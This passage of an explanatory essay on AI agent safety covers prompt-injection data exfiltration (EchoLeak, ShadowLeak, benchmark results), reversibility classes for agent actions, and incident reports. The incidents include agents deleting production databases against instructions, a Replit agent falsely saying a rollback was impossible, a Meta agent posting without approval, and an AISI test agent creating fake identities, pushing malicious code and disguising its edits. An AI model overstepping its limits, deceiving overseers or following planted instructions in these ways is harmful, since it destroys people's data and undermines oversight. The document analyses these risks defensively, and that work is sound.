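A system that can only retrieve information can still disclose it, because a retrieval request also sends data. Suppose the clinic gives its answer-only assistant a tool for looking up medicines on the web. To open a page, the assistant has to send the page's address to the website's server, and an address can contain almost any text. If a planted instruction gets the assistant to request an address that includes a patient's diagnosis, the website's owner can read the diagnosis in the server's log, even though the assistant has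 changed nothing at the clinic. Willison notes that loading an image, or showing a link for the user to click, can send data out in the same way.

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*, Copilot could read a user's emails and files but could not send an email. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could still get data out by sending the user a single email. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the answer could include a reference to an online image, with confidential data in the image's address. The program that displayed the answer fetched the image without the user clicking on anything, and the data went out with the request.

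In this case, the program around Copilot made the request, not Copilot itself. Someone who checked only the list of Copilot's tools would have found no way for data to leave the system.

Aim Security built a working demonstration of EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported the flaw privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers, so EchoLeak shows only that such an attack was possible. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

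EchoLeak may well be the first use of prompt injection to get data out of a production AI system without a click. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use with or without a click, which is doubtful, since Willison lists 14 products in which people had reported this kind of flaw between April 2023 and February 2025.

A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to their Gmail accounts. A planted email could lead the agent to find private messages, put them in a web address and visit it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer watching its own computers and network might have seen nothing. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August 2025, and there is no evidence of victims here either.

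A gate that requires approval only before write actions will miss some thefts, because web retrieval can also send data out. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded attacks, such a gate caught 18 of 29 attack actions, while one that also covered web retrieval caught all 29. Researchers now test this weakness directly. *GapLeak* (2026), for example, measures whether manipulated websites can get web agents to disclose private data.

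A read-only agent is safe from leaks only if two fairly strict conditions hold. The agent and the program that displays its answers must both be blocked from contacting addresses an attacker might control, and everyone who receives the answers must be entitled to see whatever the agent can read. An assistant that helps clinic staff search the clinic's public leaflets meets the second condition, but one that helps them search patient records probably does not.

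### Which attack succeeds more often?

Data theft succeeded more often than direct harm against most models in an early benchmark, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), even though theft requires more abilities. The benchmark combined 17 ordinary user requests, such as asking for reviews of a dentist, with 62 planted instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the instructions called for direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, which took the agent one step. The other 32 called for stealing data, which took two steps: the agent had to retrieve something private and then email it to the attacker.

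The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for four of the agents.

| Agent | Direct harm | Retrieves the data | Sends it, once retrieved | Full theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, instructed by prompt | 14.7 | 32.7 | 97.7 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4, trained to use tools | 2.9 | 10.1 | 100 | 10.1 |
| Claude 2 | 7.5 | 26.5 | 58.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 91.9 | 97.1 | 83.7 | 80.4 |

Data theft succeeded more often than direct harm against 14 of the 20 agents in the main results. Zhan and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to carry out an openly harmful act than to look something up. Retrieving a user's saved payment methods seems harmless, and once GPT-4 had the data, it almost always sent it on. When the planted text also told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, the overall success rate against the prompted GPT-4 rose from 23.6 to 47.0 per cent.

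The comparison has some weaknesses. Every stealing case gave the agent an email tool, so the benchmark did not test how often real agents have a way to send data out. The tools were simulated, and no attack took more than two steps. Some of the sorting is also debatable. For example, one "direct harm" instruction moves a user's private files to a temporary folder, which could expose them to other users of the computer.

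In newer tests, neither kind of harm is consistently easier to cause. *Bad Memory* (2026) planted instructions in the files that agents use as memory. Claude Opus 4.7 never gave up a credential but made unauthorised tool calls in 90 per cent of trials, while GPT-5.2 gave up credentials in 30 per cent of trials and never made unauthorised tool calls. Each attack had only ten trials, and the two attacks used different files, so the location of the instructions may partly explain the contrast. In *I-HITL* (2026), credential theft and the removal of a spending cap each succeeded at least once against 7 of 10 models, but neither succeeded against the Claude models.

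The strongest models resist planted instructions much better than GPT-4 did, but no recent broad test has found the risk to be zero. Yang, Bibi and colleagues tried 180 attacks on each of 12 leading models and found the lowest success rates for Claude Opus 5, at 8 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5, at 20 per cent. When the user unknowingly asked the agent to run a script that an attacker controlled, the average success rate across models was between 73 and 84 per cent. How well an agent did its tasks did not show how safe it was, since Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best average task score and a third of the attacks on it succeeded.

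*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticised InjecAgent for its simulated single calls and ran 19 models through long programming jobs on real, isolated machines. Attacks succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 3.2 to 41.9 per cent across models. Only 11 of the 56 attacks aimed to steal data. The rest corrupted files, created administrator accounts, disabled safeguards or brought in untrustworthy software.

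The agents in that test had a single tool, a command line, which they used to read and edit files, install software and contact other computers. Many coding agents work similarly. To make such an agent read-only, a deployer has to restrict the machine, for example by locking its files against changes and blocking its network connections, because removing the command line would also stop the agent from reading files.

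## Which harms can be undone?

Few deployers can take every write tool and every private record away from an agent, so they also need to know what they could repair after a failure. A leaked password is easier to deal with than a deleted archive that nobody copied, so the common rule of thumb that leaks are permanent and deletions are repairable is only a fair first guess.

### Restoration and compensation

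Restoration returns a system exactly to its earlier state, as when an administrator recovers a deleted file from a backup. Compensation makes up for a change that can't be reversed exactly. Bookkeepers used compensation long before computers existed. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) recalls their rule against altering the books. A bookkeeper who found an error marked it and added a new entry to offset it.

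Jim Gray worked out much of the theory of database transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. While a transaction is unfinished, the database can undo it from a log. Once it is complete, only another transaction can alter its effects. For example, a firm that has underpaid someone makes a second payment for the difference.

Some actions reach outside the database, such as dispensing cash or moving an aeroplane's wing flaps. Gray called these "real" actions and held that nobody can undo them. He illustrated the limits of a log with the myth of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string let him undo his journey but not his killing of the Minotaur. Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM*, also counts messages sent outside the database as real actions, but adds that compensation is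 still possible. For firing a missile, he suggests, the compensation could be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies".

Long jobs are harder to undo, because a transaction that runs for hours holds up everyone else who needs the same data. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. If the saga stops partway, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the steps already taken. An agent's work is structured in much the same way. If the clinic's assistant crashed after cancelling four of six appointments, a system using sagas would either cancel the last two or rebook the four.

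But rebooking may not put everything back. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) explain in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* that a plain undo is enough only while no other transaction has read the change. Once another transaction has read it and acted on it, the database must either undo that transaction too, which can set off a chain of reversals, or leave that transaction in place and compensate for the original change.

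One example is a flight with 100 seats, 95 of them reserved. One customer books the last five, so the airline turns away a second customer who wants three. Then the first customer cancels. The number of reserved seats is back to 95, but the second customer still has no seats. Korth and his co-authors find this outcome acceptable, and it probably is for an airline, but a patient turned away from a clinic in the same way might disagree.

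### The agent's record and the world

When an agent makes a mistake, it changes both its own record of the job and the outside world. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Revisable by Design* that software can always roll back the record by cutting the agent's context, the text the model works from, back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse changes to the world. If the clinic's operator cuts the last ten minutes from the assistant's context, the assistant has no trace of the appointments it cancelled, but they are still cancelled. It might send the same cancellation messages again.

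Zhai and colleagues sort actions into those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that can be compensated for, and those that can be neither reversed nor compensated for. They give a short proof, which follows largely from these definitions, that a better model or planner cannot avoid the harm from an action it has already taken. The deployer can reduce that harm only by changing the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function, or by arranging the job so that irreversible steps come last.

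They also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. A deployer can calculate it before the agent runs, but it is a poor measure of disclosure risk. Fetching a web page counts as changing nothing, so an assistant whose only tools search patient records and open web pages scores 1, even though a planted instruction could make it leak a diagnosis by including it in a web address it requests.

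How easily an agent's own record can be rolled back also depends on the agent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions and unfinished tasks from one session to the next. In such an agent, an instruction planted in memory can take effect long after the attacker has gone, and a deleted record can survive in a summary the agent made from it. The survey found more research on storing and retrieving this material than on recovering from errors in it.

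### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi offer a finer scheme that software can apply to a tool call before the call runs. The examples in the last column apply their definitions to the clinic.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside changes | Act | Search for Thursday's patients |
| R1, restorable | Writing the earlier state back | Act, then tell the user | Edit a private draft after saving a copy |
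| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to a state the user accepts as equivalent | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Order supplies that the clinic can return for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Change who may open patient records |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists | Never act alone | Email a diagnosis to an outsider |

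Each call has the class of its least reversible effect, and the software treats any call it does not recognise as R4. A person can still approve an R4 action. The classes do not measure severity, so a compensable action can do more damage than an irreversible one.

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements:

- someone has recorded the earlier state in full
- the actor can already write that state back without anyone else's help
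- no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state

Suppose the assistant cancels the wrong Dr Lind's appointments. If the calendar keeps its history and lets the assistant make edits, the assistant can restore the appointments during the first few minutes. Then a patient books one of the free slots online, and the clinic can no longer restore the calendar without cancelling that patient's appointment. A log of who cancelled what would meet only the first of the three requirements.

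Disclosure to an outsider fails the third requirement by definition, because the harm is that the outsider sees the information. The sender may be able to delete the message from every mailbox, but the clinic cannot erase what the reader knows. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A deployer may lower the class of other actions by giving a reason, but may not lower the class of a disclosure.

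Zhai and colleagues, by contrast, list a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. The two positions concern different harms. A correction can undo the harm from a false message, such as one with the wrong appointment time, if the patient reads it soon enough, but not the harm from a true message sent to the wrong person.

Waghmare and Sufi's rule also has a gap. When a change merely triggers a notification, they classify the change and disregard the notification. If the clinic's calendar automatically emails a cancellation notice headed "oncology" to an address the patient shares with her family, the event's rating could depend on how easily the assistant can restore the calendar entry. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

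### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 packages, with AI help. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools outside R0, more than half are labelled irreversible and only 15 per cent exactly restorable. These counts are based on draft labels for tools, so they don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

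Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. At the irreversible end of the scale, 30 of the 34 sampled R4 tools kept their label. The sample also included all 31 R1 tools, which are at the restorable end, and 30 of them moved to a higher class.

Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. Without an independent reviewer, the exercise can't show which label is right, but it does suggest that deployers should check the claim "we can put it back exactly" most carefully.

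The comparison with developers' own labels has the same weakness. Waghmare and Sufi translated the Model Context Protocol's marks, such as "read-only" and "destructive", into their classes for 481 tools and found that 118 differed from the draft. The translated marks were stricter for 85 tools and laxer for 33. An agent that relied on the marks would have used 20 tools without asking when the draft requires approval, and would have asked about 41 when it does not. Whichever labels are right, the translation cannot produce R2, the compensable class, so all 13 tools that the draft put in R2 landed in another class.

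### What the replay shows about the classes

In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, a gate that keeps track of the session caught all 29 attack actions, while a read/write rule caught 18. Once the agent has read any data, this gate treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

The recordings came from 2,158 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on AgentDojo and on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The attacker achieved its goal in 47 runs. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of these to a particular action and left out the other 18. A third rule, which applied only to high-severity actions, caught 9 of the 29. The session gate caught 11 actions that the read/write rule missed, all involving web retrieval in a simulated Slack workspace.

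This classification did not reduce interruptions in the replay, even though it lets restorable actions go ahead without approval. Over 1,209 runs with no attack, the session gate would have requested approval 1,904 times and the read/write rule 1,895 times. Adding automatic backups of private files removed only one of the session gate's requests. A cruder rule that treated every web visit as irreversible also caught all 29 attack actions, with 1,911 requests. The replay is decent evidence for putting web retrieval behind a gate, but it gives little support for having five classes. It also can't show which requests users would have approved, because it involved no users.

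### When an undo destroys other people's work

Waghmare and Sufi actually ran the undo commands, so their recovery tests are more informative. In one set of tests, an agent edited a text file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried to remove the agent's edit with one of three procedures. The table gives the results, which were the same for all four versions of the file.

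| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the file | Original text returns | Original text returns | Original text returns |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work disappears | File stays as it is | Agent's edit goes, colleague's stays |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work disappears | File stays as it is | File stays as it is |

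When no saved copy was available, the system treated the edit as R4 and did not make it.

The same problem occurred with databases. After an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it, the undo command deleted both. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only the starting and final states would have reported success.

The oddest result came from Git, the system programmers use to record versions of their files. The agent recorded one version, and a colleague then recorded another. The standard undo removed the colleague's version from the current history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file survived on disk. Because an undo is itself a write action, an agent told to clean up after itself can cause new action harm. In the Git and table tests, a check for later changes prevented the loss but left the agent's mistake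 for a person to fix.

Whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends on the browser and the type of text field. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor, which supports formatting.

All these tests used invented files on local machines, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims. The colleague's edit always came after the agent's, never during the undo. The results show that these failures happen, but not how common they are.

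### Does a graded score work better?

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score between 0 and 1. Before an agent changes anything, their software looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change. It relies on entries that a person has written in advance for each tool, each with a weight *w* for how confident that person is. A reversing step gets a score φ as follows:

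- An exact inverse scores *w*.
- An inverse that works only under a stated condition, such as a time limit, scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.
- A compensating step scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses something up for good, or has a side effect outside the system, scores 0.

The whole sequence, π, gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, φ(π) = min φ(*u*), where *u* runs over the steps. Using the minimum is sensible because five reversible steps don't make up for an irreversible one. In the version Kang and colleagues tested, the software refuses any action that scores below 0.80. Suppose the weight for cancelling an order is 0.9. With a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.81 and the software allows the action, but with a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.72 and the software refuses it.

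Kang and colleagues ran six models on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, five of the six scored lower, one of them by 0.24. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers often want, because its entries treated them as external side effects.

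The score may have contributed little to the airline gains. In a separate test with one model, the software accepted only exact inverses. The airline entries contained none, so the software blocked nearly every change, yet the task score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Kang and colleagues also point out that a task score does not measure how much harm the software prevented.

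The retail losses show that no reversibility measure accounts for whether the user wants the action. Waghmare and Sufi's rule of asking a person before an irreversible step suits such cases better than POLAR's refusal. POLAR can also ask for consent, but Kang and colleagues have no reliable comparison of its consent and refusal modes.

### Leaked passwords and deleted records

Suppose the clinic's assistant emails an outsider the password to the booking system and, on another day, a patient's diagnosis. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts both disclosures in R4, and the clinic cannot make the outsider forget either one. But the clinic can change the password so that the leaked one no longer works. It has no similar remedy for the diagnosis, which remains true of the patient.

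A leaked password does harm by giving people access, so its owner can end the harm by revoking that access. The same is true of card numbers and the keys that programs use to log in to each other. But when a diagnosis leaks, the harm comes from people knowing it, and nobody can take that knowledge back. R4 is therefore the right label for the disclosure of a password, but it overstates how lasting the resulting harm must be.

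Changing a password works only if the clinic does it before anyone uses the old one. If the outsider has already logged in and copied the patient list, a new password will not get the list back. The clinic also has to know about the leak, and it might see no sign of one caused by a flaw like EchoLeak, which needs no click from the user.

The other half of the rule of thumb depends on the backup. Last night's copy does not contain today's appointments. A copy that the assistant can reach offers little protection, because the assistant may delete it along with the records. If no separate backup exists and nobody can rebuild the records from other sources, the deletion is as permanent as the leak of the diagnosis.

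| Event | Can the clinic restore the earlier state? | Can it compensate? |
|---|---|---|
| Password leaks | No | Yes, with a new password, if nobody has used the old one |
| Diagnosis leaks | No | An apology or money, but nothing equivalent |
| Records deleted, recent separate backup | Yes, if nobody has added to or acted on the changed records | Usually unnecessary |
| Records deleted, old backup | In part | Staff may be able to re-enter the rest |
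| Records deleted, no backup | No | Only if someone can rebuild them |
| Appointment cancelled, slot taken | No | Yes, with another appointment, if the delay does no harm |

Even a perfect restoration does not undo harm that occurred before it. If a clinic recovers its calendar on Friday, that does not help a patient who went without treatment on Thursday.

The rule of thumb is right about one important difference. A clinic that keeps good backups can undo most deletions, but no preparation will let it undo the leak of a diagnosis. However, a backup that can restore every record also contains every diagnosis, so the clinic has another copy to protect from leaks.

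## What have agents' actions cost in practice, compared with their leaks?

The best-known losses from agents so far are deletions, and in the two most famous cases the owners got their data back. The damage from leaks is harder to estimate. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak have no known victims. In March 2026, an agent's mistake exposed internal data at Meta for two hours, but there is no sign that anyone took advantage of it. Leaks may have done less damage, or people may just notice them less often.

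### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion of its data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software that customers don't see, when it found login details that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

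The agent needed a token for that, a string of characters that lets a program log in to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway's software deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the live database. Its backups were deleted too, because wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, according to Railway's documentation.

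Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the newest backup he could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still paying for PocketOS but had no accounts in the restored database.

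The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026, though sources disagree about the date. Crane puts it on a Friday afternoon, the day after an announcement that Railway made on 23 April, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

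The accounts also disagree about how much data was recovered. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data. That matches Crane's first post, written about thirty hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. According to Upsun, another hosting company, Railway's chief executive then stepped in on Sunday evening. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message that Railway had recovered the data, and calls the recovery apparently complete. Railway's Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back. The later accounts are better evidence, so PocketOS probably lost little or no data in the end and had about two days of disruption.

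PocketOS could not have counted on Railway recovering its data. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread from 13 April, another Railway customer reported deleting the wrong volume, which held live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, though he doesn't say which copy Railway used for PocketOS. Later, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer docrocket-mad cited those disaster backups after someone replied that Railway could do nothing for users who had made no backups of their own.

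### The mistake and the permission

The customer on 13 April lost a live database without a rogue agent being involved. Railway let anyone with the right token delete a volume immediately through a program, while deletions through its website could be undone for 48 hours. The token also covered the whole account. Crane says Railway offered no narrower kind, while Abdelwahab says it did but admits that customers could easily end up with the broadest one. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to requests from programs, so the same mistake by an agent should now be much easier to reverse.

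The agent still did something wrong, because Crane's project rules prohibited destructive commands unless he asked for them. In Li and Zhao's terms, it exercised authority that nobody had granted, even though the token allowed the deletion. When Crane asked why, the agent apologized at length and said it had guessed instead of checking. That explanation is weak evidence about the cause because, as Live Science points out, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation.

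A similar case occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze". According to Tom's Hardware, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and Lemkin had told the agent not to make any further changes without explicit permission. The freeze evidently did not block the agent's access to the database.

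The agent then made recovery harder by telling Lemkin that he could not roll back the database. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin eventually tried it and got his data back. The false answer prolonged the effects of the action harm, though it was not itself an action harm or a disclosure harm. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that Replit's chief executive apologised, refunded Lemkin and promised to block the agent's access to live systems.

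The third deletion, in September 2026, was a different sort of mistake. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) reports that a developer working on software for analysing stock options had told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make its repairs on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. While clearing out the old environment, the agent followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files, along with the roughly 7,300 files that were due for deletion.

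The agent reported the damage itself, but the deletion had also wrecked the project's Git records. Git could still list thousands of file names but had lost their contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* notes that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says the deletion took 103 seconds and traces the story to a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the case depends on one anonymous account.

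The agents at PocketOS and Replit did things their instructions ruled out. A software-enforced rule requiring human approval would probably have stopped both. But Claude Code was doing a cleanup the developer wanted, and he might well have approved it without knowing about the pointers. Locking the live files against changes or keeping a backup the agent couldn't reach would have worked better.

OpenAI found the same mixture of small mistakes and broad access when it investigated a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said it happened mostly when users had given the coding agent full access without a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The model would try to make a temporary folder by changing the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, then delete the real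 home folder by mistake. A sandbox could have protected users' files even when the model made this mistake.

### An agent that contacted strangers

All three deletions affected the people using the agent or their customers, but agents have also targeted outsiders. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, in 10 of those runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations.

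Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people through a file-transfer service to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated machine. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

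AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete without going out of bounds, but AISI saw the same behaviour in runs with correct instructions. It does not know how far the agent understood that the people were real.

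Ten of 122 runs is about 8 per cent. This is one of the few figures here with a known denominator, but it is a poor guide to ordinary use because the settings were unusual, most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

It was also the second such case that month. Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities.

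### A forum post that exposed data

In the Meta case of March 2026, an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a question that another employee had posted on an internal discussion forum, according to The Information, which saw the company's incident report. The agent did so, then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for a while staff could see sensitive company and user data that they had no right to see. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level, according to a report from The Verge that Slashdot quotes.

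The agent's only unauthorised act was posting its answer. A person then exposed the data by following its advice. If the agent had shown the same answer only to the engineer, as intended, she might have tested it first, or she might have made the same mistake. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that Meta's report mentioned other, unspecified causes. So the agent contributed to the exposure, but it is hard to say how much.

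It is also uncertain whether any disclosure harm occurred. Engadget's source said there was no evidence that anyone used the access during the two hours it lasted, and a Meta spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled". But it is hard to prove that no employee glanced at something private.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Who was affected | Speed | When people noticed | What came back | Who bore the cost |
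|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Lemkin | Not reported | Day nine of his trial, delay unclear | The database, by rollback | Lemkin, partly offset by a refund |
| Meta, March 2026 | Meta, perhaps people in the exposed data | Two hours of exposure | Within those two hours | Proper access limits, but no way to take back anything read | Meta, as far as anyone knows |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | PocketOS, rental firms and their customers | 9 seconds | Within 10 minutes | All the data, according to Railway, after about two days | Crane and the rental firms, in manual work |
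| AISI test, July 2026 | A software maintainer and other strangers | Up to three days of activity | 28 July, up to three days after it began | AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind | AISI, GitHub and the people who had to deal with the code |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | One developer | 103 seconds | Straight afterwards, from the agent's message | No recovery reported | The developer |

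The accounts give the losses in files and hours, so nobody can calculate a total in money. The rental firms had not chosen the agent, and the GitHub maintainer had no connection with the test, yet both had to deal with the results. Crane contacted lawyers, but legal liability for such losses is a separate question.

An agent's speed limits how well a person can supervise it. Someone watching the screen could have interrupted the AISI agent at many points over three days, but hardly anyone could have read and stopped the PocketOS request in nine seconds. For a person to prevent that deletion, the request would have had to wait for approval.

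### How common are actions that nobody can undo?

Five bad cases are weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, which lets other companies build on its models. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way.

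Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these judgements. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand. Where they could check the method, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, the estimates may miss reviews that a customer's own staff carry out later, where Anthropic can't see them.

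In this sample, 0.8 per cent is about 8,000 calls. Most were probably intended, since a firm that uses an agent to answer customers wants it to send emails. The figure is also per call, and agents often make many calls in a row. If an agent made 100 calls in a session, each with an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. Real calls are not independent, and the irreversible ones probably cluster in certain jobs, so many sessions will have none. Even so, "less than one per cent" can mislead by making the risk over a whole session seem smaller than it is. Anthropic could not calculate the true figure per session because it cannot reliably link API calls into sessions.

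In the same study, Claude scored each call for risk from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records for users, which could leak them, scored 4.4. Deploying fixes to live web applications scored lower, at 3.6, even though it changes a running system and retrieving records only reads data. Deployment scored higher for autonomy, at 4.8 against 3.2 on a similar scale.

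I would not put much weight on the 0.8-point gap by itself.

Anthropic presents the scores as comparisons rather than precise measurements, and it could not tell whether a given call was real or part of a test. Still, the ranking usefully counters the assumption that a read tool is always safer. The 0.8 per cent figure, like Zhai and colleagues' reversibility ratio, may also miss the danger in reading, because looking up a record changes nothing.

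People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic reasonably interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. Monitoring can catch slow mistakes, but the PocketOS database was lost too quickly for it to have helped.

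### Why incident reports cannot give rates

The number of public reports depends on much more than how often agents cause harm. It is roughly

R = N × h × d × p

where N is the number of times people use agents, h is the share of uses that cause harm, d is the share of harmful uses that somebody notices, and p is the share of those that somebody makes public. The public sees only R. A rise in reports could mean that agents have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested.

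The same formula shows why we can't tell from the number of reports whether deletions or leaks are more common. Suppose there are 100 harmful deletions and 100 harmful leaks. If people notice 90 of the deletions and 10 of the leaks, and publish a tenth of what they notice, the public record will contain nine deletions and one leak.

Incidents are also publicized unevenly. Crane and Lemkin described their own cases on social media, while the Meta case came out because a reporter saw internal documents. It can also be unclear whether an agent caused an incident. Engadget mentions a 13-hour Amazon Web Services outage that involved Amazon's coding agent Kiro, apparently by coincidence.

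Incident records can stay wrong even for well-known cases. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, still lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. The database was recovered, and thirty hours was only how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also records significant data loss at Replit, although Lemkin got his data back. Someone adding up losses from these entries would wrongly count both databases as lost.

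### Why leaks may stay hidden longer

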